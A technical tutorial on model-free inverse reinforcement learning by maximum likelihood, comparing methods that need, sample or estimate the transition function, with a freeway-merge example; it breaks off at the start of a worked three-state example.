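# Inverse reinforcement learning without a transition model: inferring rewards by maximum likelihood

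## The problem and the likelihood to be maximized

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward someone appears to have been pursuing from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem matters because people can often show how to do a task more easily than they can score it. For example, a driver may know how to merge into traffic but be unable to say how many points a safe gap is worth compared with saving ten seconds.

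Suppose driver A is in the right-hand lane of a congested freeway, just behind car C, and car B is coming down the ramp and needs a gap. A can slow down to let B in, hold her speed, or accelerate and close the gap. Whoever writes the software for B would like to know what A cares about. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses this merge as its running example, and *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Jain, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) fits a version of it to recordings of real traffic.

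### The parts of the model

A *state* s describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. Jain and colleagues describe A's state by five variables: her distance to B, her distance to C, her speed relative to each, and whether B is a truck. They divide each of the first four into five intervals, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 states. An *action* a is something A can do in a state, and here there are five, ranging from hard braking to hard acceleration.

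The *transition function* T(s, a, s') is the probability that the next state is s' when A takes action a in state s. If A brakes lightly, B may move into the gap, or B's driver may hesitate and stay on the ramp, so several next states have nonzero probability. T accounts for everything on the road that A does not control, including how the other drivers behave.

The *reward* R(s, a) is a number for how much A values taking a in s. The methods here mostly build it as a weighted sum of *features*, which are known functions of state and action:

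R_θ(s, a) = θ_1 φ_1(s, a) + θ_2 φ_2(s, a) + … + θ_K φ_K(s, a)

One feature in the merging model equals 0 when A accelerates with less than 35 feet between her and C, and 1 otherwise. The analyst picks the features, and the problem is to estimate their unknown weights θ_k.

A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step A has to wait for it. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. A *policy* π(s, a) gives the probability that A takes action a in state s. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following a stated policy afterwards. Researchers call the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor together a Markov decision process.

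A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, (s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), …, (s_n, a_n), without rewards. The person who produced it is conventionally called "the expert", even if she is an ordinary commuter.

### The probability of a demonstration

To judge candidate weights against the record, an analyst needs a rule that turns Q-values into predicted actions. If the rule is that the expert always takes the action with the highest Q-value, any departure from the predicted action has probability zero, and a single one is enough to reject the weights. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied when the maintenance superintendent of a city bus company replaced engines. A simple model of optimal replacement implies that he would replace each engine once it reached a fixed mileage. The actual replacements came at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so the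 deterministic rule rejects every reward one might propose.

The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann policy* (also called softmax or logit), which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

π_θ(s, a) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q_θ(s, a'))

The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly choices favour higher Q-values. When the expert chooses between two actions whose Q-values differ by 2, the expert picks the better one about 55% of the time with β = 0.1, about 88% with β = 1, and nearly always with β = 5.

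Now the probability of a whole demonstration follows by multiplying along the sequence. The first state occurs with some probability, the expert picks an action, the world produces a next state, the expert picks again, and so on:

P(x; θ) = P(s_1) · π_θ(s_1, a_1) · T(s_1, a_1, s_2) · π_θ(s_2, a_2) · T(s_2, a_2, s_3) · … · π_θ(s_n, a_n)

If there are several demonstrations, and they are independent of one another given the weights, their probabilities multiply too. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the θ that makes this product as large as possible. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so everyone works with the logarithm, which has its maximum in the same place and turns the product into a sum:

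L(θ) = Σ_x [ log P(s_1) + Σ_i log π_θ(s_i, a_i) + Σ_i log T(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) ]

Suppose an algorithm climbs this function by following its gradient, meaning the derivative with respect to each weight. The first and last terms contain no θ. How likely B's driver is to hesitate when A brakes is a fact about the road and about B, and A's taste for safety does not enter into it. The derivatives of those terms are therefore zero, and only the action probabilities are left:

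∂L/∂θ_k = Σ_x Σ_i ∂ log π_θ(s_i, a_i) / ∂θ_k

This step is exact however random the transitions are. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) drops the same factors in a Bayesian setting, where the aim is a probability distribution over rewards and the transition terms cancel between the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. Econometricians call the likelihood "full" if it keeps the transition terms and "partial" if it has only the action probabilities. Rust had a reason to keep the transition terms, since he was also estimating how fast buses accumulate mileage. They don't affect the estimate for someone who wants only the reward weights and already has a way to compute Q.

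### How the transition function comes back

At this point it may look as if the transition function has gone for good. It has not, because each action probability depends on Q-values, and a Q-value is a forecast. Written out, the Q-function satisfies

Q_θ(s, a) = R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Σ_a' π_θ(s', a') Q_θ(s', a')

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, with T giving the weights in that average.

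Suppose light braking gives A an immediate reward of −1, and A's next state has a value of 10 if B then merges smoothly and 4 if B hesitates. Holding speed has a Q-value of 6 either way. With γ = 0.99 and an 80% chance of a smooth merge, braking has a Q-value of −1 + 0.99 × 8.8, or about 7.7. With a 30% chance, it is −1 + 0.99 × 5.8, or about 4.7. With β = 1, the Boltzmann policy has A braking 85% of the time on the first road and 22% of the time on the second, even though her reward function is the same on both. An analyst who sees A brake but is wrong about how ramp drivers respond will therefore attribute the wrong preferences to her.

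Differentiating the Boltzmann policy shows where this enters the fitting. For one recorded pair (s, a), the contribution to the gradient is

β [ ∂Q_θ(s, a)/∂θ_k − Σ_a' π_θ(s, a') ∂Q_θ(s, a')/∂θ_k ]

T does not appear explicitly, but every derivative of Q depends on it, so T matters in any truly sequential decision problem. It drops out of the likelihood in two cases. If γ = 0, the expert cares only about the immediate reward and the future term vanishes. If the next state does not depend on the action, the future term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Rust points out that this second case is the older, static theory of discrete choice.

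Jain and colleagues build their method on this division. The gradient of the log-likelihood does not involve the transition function T directly, so any way of computing Q without T also gives the whole gradient without T. The natural approach is to replace the average over all possible next states with observed next states. How well that works depends on which observations are available.

### Where the method came from

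Economists reached this likelihood first. Rust described his bus study as the "inverse" of the standard maintenance problem because he used observed engine states and replacement decisions to infer the costs that would make those decisions optimal. He wrote the likelihood as a product of choice and transition probabilities, as above, and maximized it with two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the parameters. For every parameter value it tries, the inner loop must solve for the value function again, which requires T.

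In machine learning, Stuart Russell named the problem in 1998 and sketched a maximum-likelihood algorithm for it. The paper that got the field going, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), instead used linear programming. Because many rewards fit any given behaviour, it looked for one that separates the expert's policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives. In 2011, Monica Babeş-Vroman, Vukosi Marivate, Kaushik Subramanian and Michael Littman maximized the likelihood directly by gradient ascent. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) gives a fuller account. Vroman's algorithm takes the transition function as an input, a requirement that Jain, Doshi and Banerjee removed in 2019.

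Others had done without a transition model before Jain and colleagues. Abdeslam Boularias, Jens Kober and Jan Peters published a model-free method in 2011, based on relative entropy rather than on this likelihood. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) also avoids estimating the dynamics, and assumes neither a formula for them nor a simulator to sample from. Jain and colleagues added a version of the maximum-likelihood method that doesn't need a second set of trajectories, from non-experts.

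The economic and machine-learning lines of work share a model. In *dynamic discrete choice*, the econometric study of sequential decisions, the expert always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a shock, drawn afresh every period, that she sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution with scale 1/β, averaging over them yields exactly the Boltzmann formula. The value of the next state is then the log-sum-exp of its Q-values, (1/β) log Σ_a' exp(β Q(s', a')), whereas the textbook Bellman equation uses their maximum. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and co-authors derived the same choice probabilities and the same equation for Q in entropy-based IRL by looking for the most random policy consistent with the expert's average feature totals.

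*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the correspondence term by term. Economists attribute the randomness in choices to the analyst's ignorance, while the entropy version treats the agent as if she preferred to mix her actions. Choices recorded in a single environment cannot distinguish these interpretations, because both assign them the same probability.

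Other Boltzmann likelihoods define Q differently. Bajgar and colleagues use the ordinary maximum in the equation for Q, while Vroman uses a Boltzmann-weighted mean. For Q-values of 7.7 and 6 with β = 1, the maximum is 7.7, the weighted mean is about 7.4 and the log-sum-exp is about 7.9. These differences are small, but they affect every earlier Q-value, so weights fitted with different versions are not interchangeable.

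### What "model-free" leaves open

Rawat and Rust use "model-free" as it is used in reinforcement learning, for methods that work from sampled transitions (s, a, s') without knowing or estimating T. They add that econometricians often call a method "model-based" when it uses historical data, because one could estimate T from those data. Even within machine learning, "model-free" covers three quite different kinds of access to the environment.

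The most restricted condition is having only the demonstrations, as Jain and colleagues do. This is hard because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula contains the Q-value of every action in the state, including those the expert never took. If A never brakes hard in the recordings, they don't show what follows hard braking, yet computing the likelihood requires a value for it. The merging model has 1,250 × 5 = 6,250 state-action pairs, and its twelve demonstrations leave some states unvisited. The learner therefore needs some assumption about the actions and states missing from the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) identifies the main difficulty of offline IRL as the learner's inability to explore behaviour absent from the demonstrations.

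A larger log of transitions eases the problem because it includes other drivers who did brake hard and records what happened next. These drivers need not share A's preferences, because T is the same for anyone who takes that action in that state, provided the state description is good enough. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) formalizes this by using the expert's data to estimate her policy and a batch from a more exploratory policy to estimate the transitions. Such a log can be used for a model-free estimate of Q just as well as for an explicit estimate of T. It doesn't help with actions that nobody in it took.

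The third kind of access is the ability to try actions and see what follows. A learner can then run its current guess at the policy, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and correct the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method that trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, depends on fresh samples of the learner's behaviour. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports that current IRL approaches need up to thousands of policy rollouts, each a complete run of a policy in the environment. These may be easy to run in a simulator, but on a freeway each one would involve a real car testing how other drivers react.

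## Deciding whether a transition model is needed

Computing the likelihood requires Q-values for every action in each recorded state. To get them, some established methods take the transition function T as an input. Others use extra trajectories or fresh trials instead of T, or estimate T from data before fitting the reward. The choice of method also affects what an analyst concludes about the expert, because several methods avoid T by assuming that randomness in the transitions hardly matters.

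### Solving for Q with a known model

The most direct method is the 2011 gradient ascent of Babeş-Vroman and her co-authors. It begins with arbitrary feature weights and sweeps repeatedly over all states and actions. Each sweep updates every Q-value and its derivative with respect to each weight:

∂Q(s, a)/∂θ_k = φ_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') ∂V(s')/∂θ_k

Here V(s') is the value of the next state, which this method defines as the Boltzmann-weighted mean of that state's Q-values. After enough sweeps, the method uses the derivatives to compute the gradient of the log-likelihood, moves the weights a small step along that gradient, and starts the sweeps again with the new reward.

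Vroman illustrates the algorithm with a 5-by-5 grid in which a single recorded path runs from a start square to a goal and avoids some puddles. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower for puddles than for dry ground, and it gives the recorded path a probability of about 17%. Inferring anything about puddles requires the information that a route through them would also have reached the goal. The recorded path doesn't include such a route, so this information comes entirely from the transition model T. The main advantage of having a model is that it provides the consequences of actions the expert never took.

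The drawback of using a transition model is that someone has to provide it. For the freeway merge, T is a table of 1,250 × 5 × 1,250 entries, or about 7.8 million, though most would be zero. Adding a state variable with five intervals would make the table 25 times larger.

A smaller concern is whether the sweeps always converge when the horizon is infinite, which Vroman (2014) left open. The Boltzmann-weighted mean can change by more than its inputs do. Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values 2 and 0, and β = 1. Raising the 2 to 2.5 raises the weighted mean by about 0.55, so an error can grow from one sweep to the next even after discounting by 0.99. The log-sum-exp rises by only 0.45. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Sweeps based on the soft Bellman equation, which uses the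 log-sum-exp for the next state's value, therefore multiply the largest error by at most γ each time and converge to a unique answer.

### Weighting whole trajectories

Maximum entropy IRL starts from trajectories instead of single actions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average feature totals match the expert's. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. If every action has a certain outcome, a trajectory's probability under this distribution is proportional to exp(total reward).

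Applying the Boltzmann rule to ordinary Q-values gives different probabilities from weighting whole trajectories. Suppose three routes from home to work are equally good. Two of them share their first road, and the third starts on another road. Ordinary Q-values assume the best continuation, so they are equal for the two first roads, and the routes get probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Weighting whole trajectories gives each route a third. The soft Bellman equation does too, because having two equally good continuations adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the value of the shared road.

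The method suited its first application, in which Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh on a road network with over 300,000 segments. The street map provided the transition model T, since a driver who turned left at a junction ended up on the road to the left.

Where outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 paper relies on a shortcut. Imagine fixing in advance how every chance event will turn out. The world is then deterministic, and the exponential rule applies. Averaging over all the ways chance could turn out is generally intractable, so the paper assumes that transition randomness has "a limited effect on behavior" and that the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is the same in every case. The result is

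P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward) × product of the transition probabilities along it

This shortcut models the expert as someone who seeks risk. Suppose driver A can hold her speed for a sure reward of 0, or accelerate for a reward of +2 or −2 with equal chance. Accelerating gains her nothing on average, but it has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76, while holding speed has a weight of e⁰ = 1. The model therefore predicts that she accelerates 3.76/4.76 = 79% of the time. Among the trajectories in which she accelerates, it assigns a probability of 98% to the +2 reward, although the true probability is 50%. The shortcut fails here because it treats the normalizer as constant, when it is about 8.4 if accelerating would yield +2 and about 1.1 if it would yield −2.

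*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the bias by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. A transition with probability ½ then appears as a penalty of log 2, as if the agent could choose the outcome by giving up about 0.69 of reward. In the paper's example, an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a reward of −100. The model can give the shortcut a higher probability if the discount factor is low enough, even though the safe path always has the higher expected return.

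The bias also distorts the fitted reward. Suppose the stakes are one unit either way, and θ is the unknown weight that A puts on a unit. If A accelerates half the time, with as many good outcomes as bad, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0, because any other value predicts that she accelerates more than half the time. The analyst would conclude that she does not care about the outcome, when she may care a great deal and see that the gamble is fair.

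Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the bias by changing which entropy they maximize. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the world, so a distribution can score well by steering towards uncertain outcomes. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in the expert's actions, given what she knows when she acts. Without discounting and with β = 1, the two versions amount to different equations for Q:

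2008: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + log Σ_s' T(s, a, s') exp V(s')

2010: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_s' T(s, a, s') V(s')

In both equations, V(s') is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in s'. The earlier equation averages the exponentials of V(s'), so a good outcome counts for far more than an equally bad one, and the value of A's gamble is log 3.76, or 1.32. The later equation averages V(s') itself, so the gamble has a value of 0 and a 50% probability of being chosen. With deterministic transitions, each average has only one term, so the equations agree.

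The 2010 equation is the soft Bellman equation. If the features are fixed in advance, fitting the weights is a convex problem, so gradient methods reach the best weights. The gradient is the expert's average feature totals minus those the model predicts. If the expert brakes hard less often than the model predicts, the weight on hard braking goes down.

But the method needs T twice, first to compute Q by working backwards and then to predict, working forwards, how often the expert visits each state. Gleave and Toyer add that the feature-matching gradient equals the likelihood gradient only if the recorded transitions occur as often as T predicts. This is a reasonable approximation for a large set of demonstrations, but not for a small one.

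### Replacing the model with sampled trajectories

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to keep the trajectory weighting without knowing T. They begin with a baseline policy, such as choosing every action with equal probability, and the distribution Q(τ) over trajectories τ that this policy would produce in the real environment. They then look for another distribution P(τ) that stays as close as possible to the baseline:

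minimize Σ_τ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

The quantity being minimized is the *relative entropy*, which is zero when the distributions are equal. The constraint is that each average feature total under P must lie within a small tolerance of the expert's. The tolerance allows for the fact that a handful of demonstrations only estimate those totals. The solution reweights the baseline by the exponential of the reward:

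P(τ) ∝ D(τ) U(τ) exp(Σ_k θ_k f_k(τ))

Here f_k(τ) is the discounted total of feature k along the trajectory. The baseline factors into D(τ), the product of the transition probabilities, and U(τ), the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities.

To adjust the weights, the algorithm needs the average feature totals under P. It estimates them by importance sampling, which means taking trajectories from one distribution and reweighting them to represent another. Suppose some other policy drove the same road and produced the sampled trajectories. Each of them had probability D(τ) q(τ), where q(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities. Its importance weight is therefore

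D(τ) U(τ) exp(Σ_k θ_k f_k(τ)) / [D(τ) q(τ)] = [U(τ) / q(τ)] exp(Σ_k θ_k f_k(τ))

D(τ) cancels because other drivers respond to an action the same way no matter who takes it. The remaining factors depend only on policies and features.

Suppose the sampling policy is the same as the baseline, and three sampled trajectories have total rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under the current reward weights. Their importance weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which normalize to 9%, 24% and 67%. If only the last trajectory contains a hard brake, the estimated average is 0.67 hard brakes per trajectory. If the expert averages 0.1, the algorithm lowers the reward weight on hard braking and recomputes the importance weights using the same samples.

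Besides the demonstrations, the algorithm needs non-expert trajectories that include the alternatives the expert passed up, along with the probability that the sampling policy would take each action. Both are easy to get when a computer picks actions at random in a simulator. With a log of ordinary driving, an analyst would first have to estimate the drivers' policy to get these probabilities.

The bias towards risk remains after the cancellation. P(τ) still multiplies transition probabilities by the exponential of the reward, as the 2008 model does, and the optimization doesn't constrain P to match the real odds of a coin toss. With a uniform baseline, A's gamble again gets a probability of 79%. Relative entropy IRL therefore misjudges random outcomes, which is a problem for an analyst who switches to it because the road is unpredictable and so hard to model.

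### Running new trials

Importance weights become unreliable when few samples resemble the trajectories that score highly under the current reward. If two sampled trajectories differ by 10 in total reward, one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so the estimate may depend almost entirely on a single trajectory.

Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, addresses this by updating the sampling policy. After each change to the reward, it runs a few steps of reinforcement learning so that the policy collects more of the new reward, then draws new trajectories from it. Importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch, so the policy does not have to be optimal each time. According to Rawat and Rust, this shortcut and the use of neural networks instead of hand-picked features brought maximum entropy IRL to continuous control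 problems such as robot movement.

*Adversarial IRL*, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed in 2018 (the preprint appeared in 2017), dispenses with the importance weights. Like generative adversarial imitation learning, it trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the current policy's, but it gives the classifier a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(s, a)]

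D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert, and f is the learned function. The policy receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which equals f(s, a) − log π(s, a).

Suppose the expert brakes 80% of the time in some state and the current policy brakes 20% of the time, and both visit the state equally often. The ideal classifier gives braking an 80% chance of coming from the expert, so the policy's reward for braking is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and it starts to brake more. Training ends when the policy is indistinguishable from the expert and the classifier's output D is 50% everywhere. At that point f(s, a) = log π(s, a), where π is now the expert's policy.

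The log-probability of braking reflects both what A likes and what she expects to happen afterwards, so that result is not yet a reward. The 2018 method therefore splits f into a reward term and a term built from state values, but this is guaranteed to recover the reward only under restrictive conditions.

Gleave and Toyer point out that both methods rely on deterministic transitions. Guided cost learning uses the 2008 trajectory weighting and has the same problem with risk. Adversarial IRL can start from causal entropy, but many of its key results require deterministic transitions. They also warn of an implementation problem when trials can end early. If the learned reward happens to be positive at every step, the policy learns to keep the trial going. In Hopper, a simulated task in which a one-legged robot falls over easily, a constant positive reward until the fall is enough to produce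 competent-looking movement. An analyst could mistake this for successful inference even though the algorithm has learned nothing about the expert's preferences.

Each update also needs new trials. If these run in a simulator, somebody has already written a transition model, and the learning algorithm samples from it without using the probabilities directly. Rawat and Rust similarly observe that most successful recent applications of reinforcement learning train in simulators, even when the algorithm is model-free.

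### Estimating the model first

The remaining option is to estimate T from recorded transitions and then use a method that requires T. The simplest estimator is a frequency count. If a log contains ten cases of light braking in some state, and driver B merged smoothly in eight of them, the estimated probability is 80%. With so few cases, an error of 13 percentage points would be typical.

In the earlier merge example, A's next state was worth 6 more if B merged smoothly than if B hesitated. With γ = 0.99, an error of ten percentage points in the estimated chance of a smooth merge shifts the Q-value of braking by 0.99 × 6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.59. The fitted reward for braking has to shift by the same amount in the opposite direction, because A's observed behaviour determines how attractive braking must be overall.

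Suppose the true chance is 80%, and A brakes 85% of the time. An analyst who believes the chance is 30% can still reproduce her behaviour perfectly by giving light braking an immediate reward of about +2 instead of −1. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that A enjoys braking.

Errors can also accumulate along a trajectory. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the estimated model gives an average next-state value that is off by 0.1 at every step, a Q-value can be off by as much as 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9. Errors that shift the Q-values of all actions in a state equally don't change the action probabilities, since the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between Q-values.

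Actions missing from the data cause more trouble than noisy counts. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, observe that expert data show only desired behaviour in desired states. A may never brake hard, for example, which leaves no data for estimating what hard braking does. If the transition model guesses that it leads to high reward, the fit gives hard braking a large negative reward to explain why A avoids it.

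In a car-racing simulation with 5,100 states, Boularias and colleagues gave the model-based method a list of the possible next states for each action, so it had to estimate only the probability of success. It recovered a reward close to the expert's. In a grid of only 2,500 squares, where every trajectory began at a random square, the learned model was inaccurate, and the same method missed the high reward at the goal. These are toy problems, and the experimenters were promoting a rival method, but the results suggest that knowing the form of T matters more than the number of states.

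Herman and colleagues propose estimating the reward and the transitions together by maximizing the full likelihood, including its transition terms. The algorithm starts with frequency counts, then repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equation, computes how Q responds to every parameter and takes a gradient step. Changing a parameter of T also changes Q, so the expert's choices help to estimate the transitions and can provide some information even about those nobody observed. If A readily brakes for cars on the ramp, that is evidence that she expects them to merge, even in states where the recordings show few merges.

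An explicit transition model also separates what A believes about the road from how the road works. Her choices depend on her beliefs, so if she wrongly thinks ramp drivers are timid, even a perfectly accurate T will give the wrong reward. Methods that feed observed transitions straight into Q assume that the expert forecasts correctly. An explicit model lets an analyst relax that assumption, but different combinations of rewards and beliefs can imply the same choices. For example, A would make the same choices with a reward of −1 and a belief that a smooth merge has an 80% chance as with a reward of +2 and a belief that the chance is 30%. The analyst therefore needs independent information about either the reward or the beliefs to infer the other. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers knew that a server wants to win the game, and could therefore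 infer the servers' beliefs about where to aim.

Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, which Siliang Zeng and co-authors introduced in 2023, first learns a transition model from logged data. It then alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward in that model and adjusting the reward to make the expert's actions more likely. To make the modelled expert cautious where the data have gaps, the policy step subtracts a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty about an action. One common measure of uncertainty is how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ.

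Suppose the learned model has no data on hard braking but gives it a Q-value of 8, compared with 6 for holding speed. With β = 1 and only these two actions, the model predicts that A will brake hard 88% of the time. She never does, so the fit sharply lowers the reward for hard braking. A penalty of 4 reduces the Q-value to 4 and the predicted probability to 12%, so the fit lowers the reward much less. The penalty therefore keeps an unsupported prediction about the road from strongly affecting the preferences inferred for A.

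The penalty cannot supply the missing observations. If A avoids hard braking because she hates it, the penalty makes the inferred reward understate her dislike. The size of the penalty determines how much of her behaviour counts as caution and how much as preference, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to choose the right size.

### When a model is the better choice

A model is worth having if T has a known, simple form. In Rust's study of bus engines, for example, mileage rises by one of a few increments each month, and replacing the engine resets it to zero. A few probabilities describe the whole process, and data from every bus in the fleet can be used to estimate them. The model then reliably predicts the consequences of rare actions, whereas a method using only raw transitions would have to learn them from very few examples.

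Rawat and Rust report the same judgement from Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt, who developed a model-free estimator. Adusumilli and Eckardt concede that their estimator is less efficient than full maximum likelihood when the transitions have a known parametric form, and this concession deserves some weight because it counts against their own method. As the form becomes richer, the model-based methods deteriorate and eventually do worse than the model-free estimator.

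A model also helps for predicting behaviour under new conditions. An analyst who wants to forecast how A would drive if the ramp were longer needs transitions for the longer ramp, regardless of how she estimated the reward.

At the other extreme, Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialized fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The state includes the episode's text, and it is unclear how anyone would specify a reader's beliefs about the next episode's text. A method that uses the episodes people actually read next avoids having to specify those beliefs.

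Estimates made without T are still subject to sampling error. If an algorithm updates a table of Q-values by repeatedly replaying the same small log, it ends up, for the actions the log covers, with the values implied by a T estimated from the log's frequency counts. Model-free estimation is useful mainly when T is too complicated to write down, not when data are merely scarce.

The freeway merge is more like the fiction-reader example than the bus-engine example, because no simple formula describes how other drivers react. An analyst who has only the twelve demonstrations must estimate Q-values directly from them.

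| Method | Transition function | Data besides the demonstrations | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based maximum likelihood | Known | None | T is wrong, or there are too many states to sweep |
| Maximum entropy IRL (2008) | Known | None | Chance matters, since it favours risky actions |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL (2010) | Known | None | T is wrong, or there are too many states to sweep |
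| Relative entropy IRL | Not needed | Trajectories from a policy with known action probabilities | Chance matters, or a few samples dominate |
| Guided cost learning | Not needed | New trials as the reward changes | Trials are costly, or chance matters |
| Adversarial IRL | Not needed | New trials as the reward changes | Trials are costly, or chance undermines its guarantees |
| Frequency counts, then a model-based method | Estimated first | Transitions that cover the alternatives | Actions are rare or missing in the data |
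| Joint estimation of rewards and dynamics | Estimated with the reward | None, but T needs a parametric form | Beliefs and rewards explain the same choices |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | Estimated first, with a penalty for uncertainty | Logged transitions | The penalty is too large or too small |

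## Choosing features and seeing how their weights enter the likelihood

After settling how to compute Q-values, an analyst still has to decide what the reward can depend on. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst does this by choosing the features. Fitting changes only the weights, so two situations with the same features always get the same reward.

### What the features can express

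Jain and colleagues give driver A three features, each equal to 0 or 1. The safety feature, taken from the merging model, is 1 unless she accelerates too close to the car ahead. The travel-time feature is 1 when she holds her speed or accelerates. The truck feature is 1 when she accelerates and the merging vehicle is a truck.

This list allows only five different rewards across the model's 6,250 state-action pairs. Braking always earns θ_1, and holding speed always earns θ_1 + θ_2. Accelerating earns θ_2, plus θ_1 if the gap is large enough and θ_3 if there is a truck. Because hard and light braking always earn the same reward, no choice of weights can represent a driver who dislikes hard braking for its own sake. In the model, A can prefer light braking only because of what happens afterwards.

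Using only zeros and ones is less restrictive than it seems. Jain and colleagues point out that an analyst can always convert other features into binary ones, though this produces more features. For example, five binary features can represent the distance to the car ahead, one for each interval of distance. The reward can then rise and fall in any pattern across the intervals, whereas with a single numerical feature it would have to follow a straight line. The analyst must estimate five weights instead of one.

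At the extreme, this gives one feature for every state-action pair. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) observe in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to fitting an arbitrary reward. For the merge, it would mean estimating 6,250 weights from twelve demonstrations. In one test, they avoid the problem by dividing a grid of 100 squares into 2-by-2 blocks with one feature each, which leaves 25 weights. In another, a sailing task, they use six features that describe the boat's direction relative to the wind and the delay from changing tack. These features mean the same thing everywhere on the grid, so what the analyst learns in one place applies in another.

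According to *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), well-chosen features help a learner generalize from few demonstrations, but choosing them is laborious for experts and novices alike, and the features may still fail to capture complex behaviour.

A missing feature lowers the likelihood, but an analyst can easily overlook this. Suppose A considers only the present step. She brakes for 90% of trucks and 50% of cars, and half of the merging vehicles are trucks. Without a feature for trucks, the best-fitting model predicts her overall braking rate, 70%, for every vehicle. Over 100 decisions, its log-likelihood is about −61, compared with −51 for a model that distinguishes trucks from cars. An analyst who never thinks of trucks sees only the −61 and may not realize that a better fit is possible. The model without the truck feature would also predict 70%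 braking on a road without trucks, where A would brake half the time. And if trucks tend to merge into small gaps, a feature for small gaps would pick up some of the truck effect, and the analyst would overestimate how much A cares about gaps.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that lacks some of the features the expert cares about. They define the *teaching risk*, which measures how far a policy that looks optimal to the learner can fall short under the true reward. They propose that the expert add to the learner's features, since more demonstrations alone may not reveal what is missing.

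### From features to Q-values

Suppose the analyst fixes a policy μ for everything after the present action. It could be any policy, provided it stays the same when the weights change. The agent takes action a in state s, follows μ from then on, and collects this discounted total along one possible future:

Σ_t γ^t Σ_k θ_k φ_k(s_t, a_t) = Σ_k θ_k Σ_t γ^t φ_k(s_t, a_t)

The right-hand side only changes the order of addition. It first totals each feature over time, then multiplies the total by the feature's weight. The weights are the same in every possible future, so they also stay outside when we average over futures:

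Q_θ(s, a) = Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(s, a)

Here ψ_k(s, a) is the *discounted feature count*, the expected discounted total of feature k after taking a in s and then following μ. It satisfies the same kind of equation as Q, with the feature in place of the reward:

ψ_k(s, a) = φ_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Σ_a' μ(s', a') ψ_k(s', a')

This equation contains the transition function T but not the weights, so an analyst can solve it once for each feature before fitting, instead of solving for Q again every time the weights change. For the merge, the results would fill a table of 3 × 6,250 = 18,750 numbers.

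This small example can be worked out by hand. It has three states, A, B and C, unrelated to the three cars. In state A, the expert chooses L or R. Action L leads to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2, while R always leads to C. In B, the expert can "take", which earns the problem's only feature, or "leave", which earns nothing. Both actions in C earn nothing. The episode ends after one action in B or C. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the inverse temperature β is 1.

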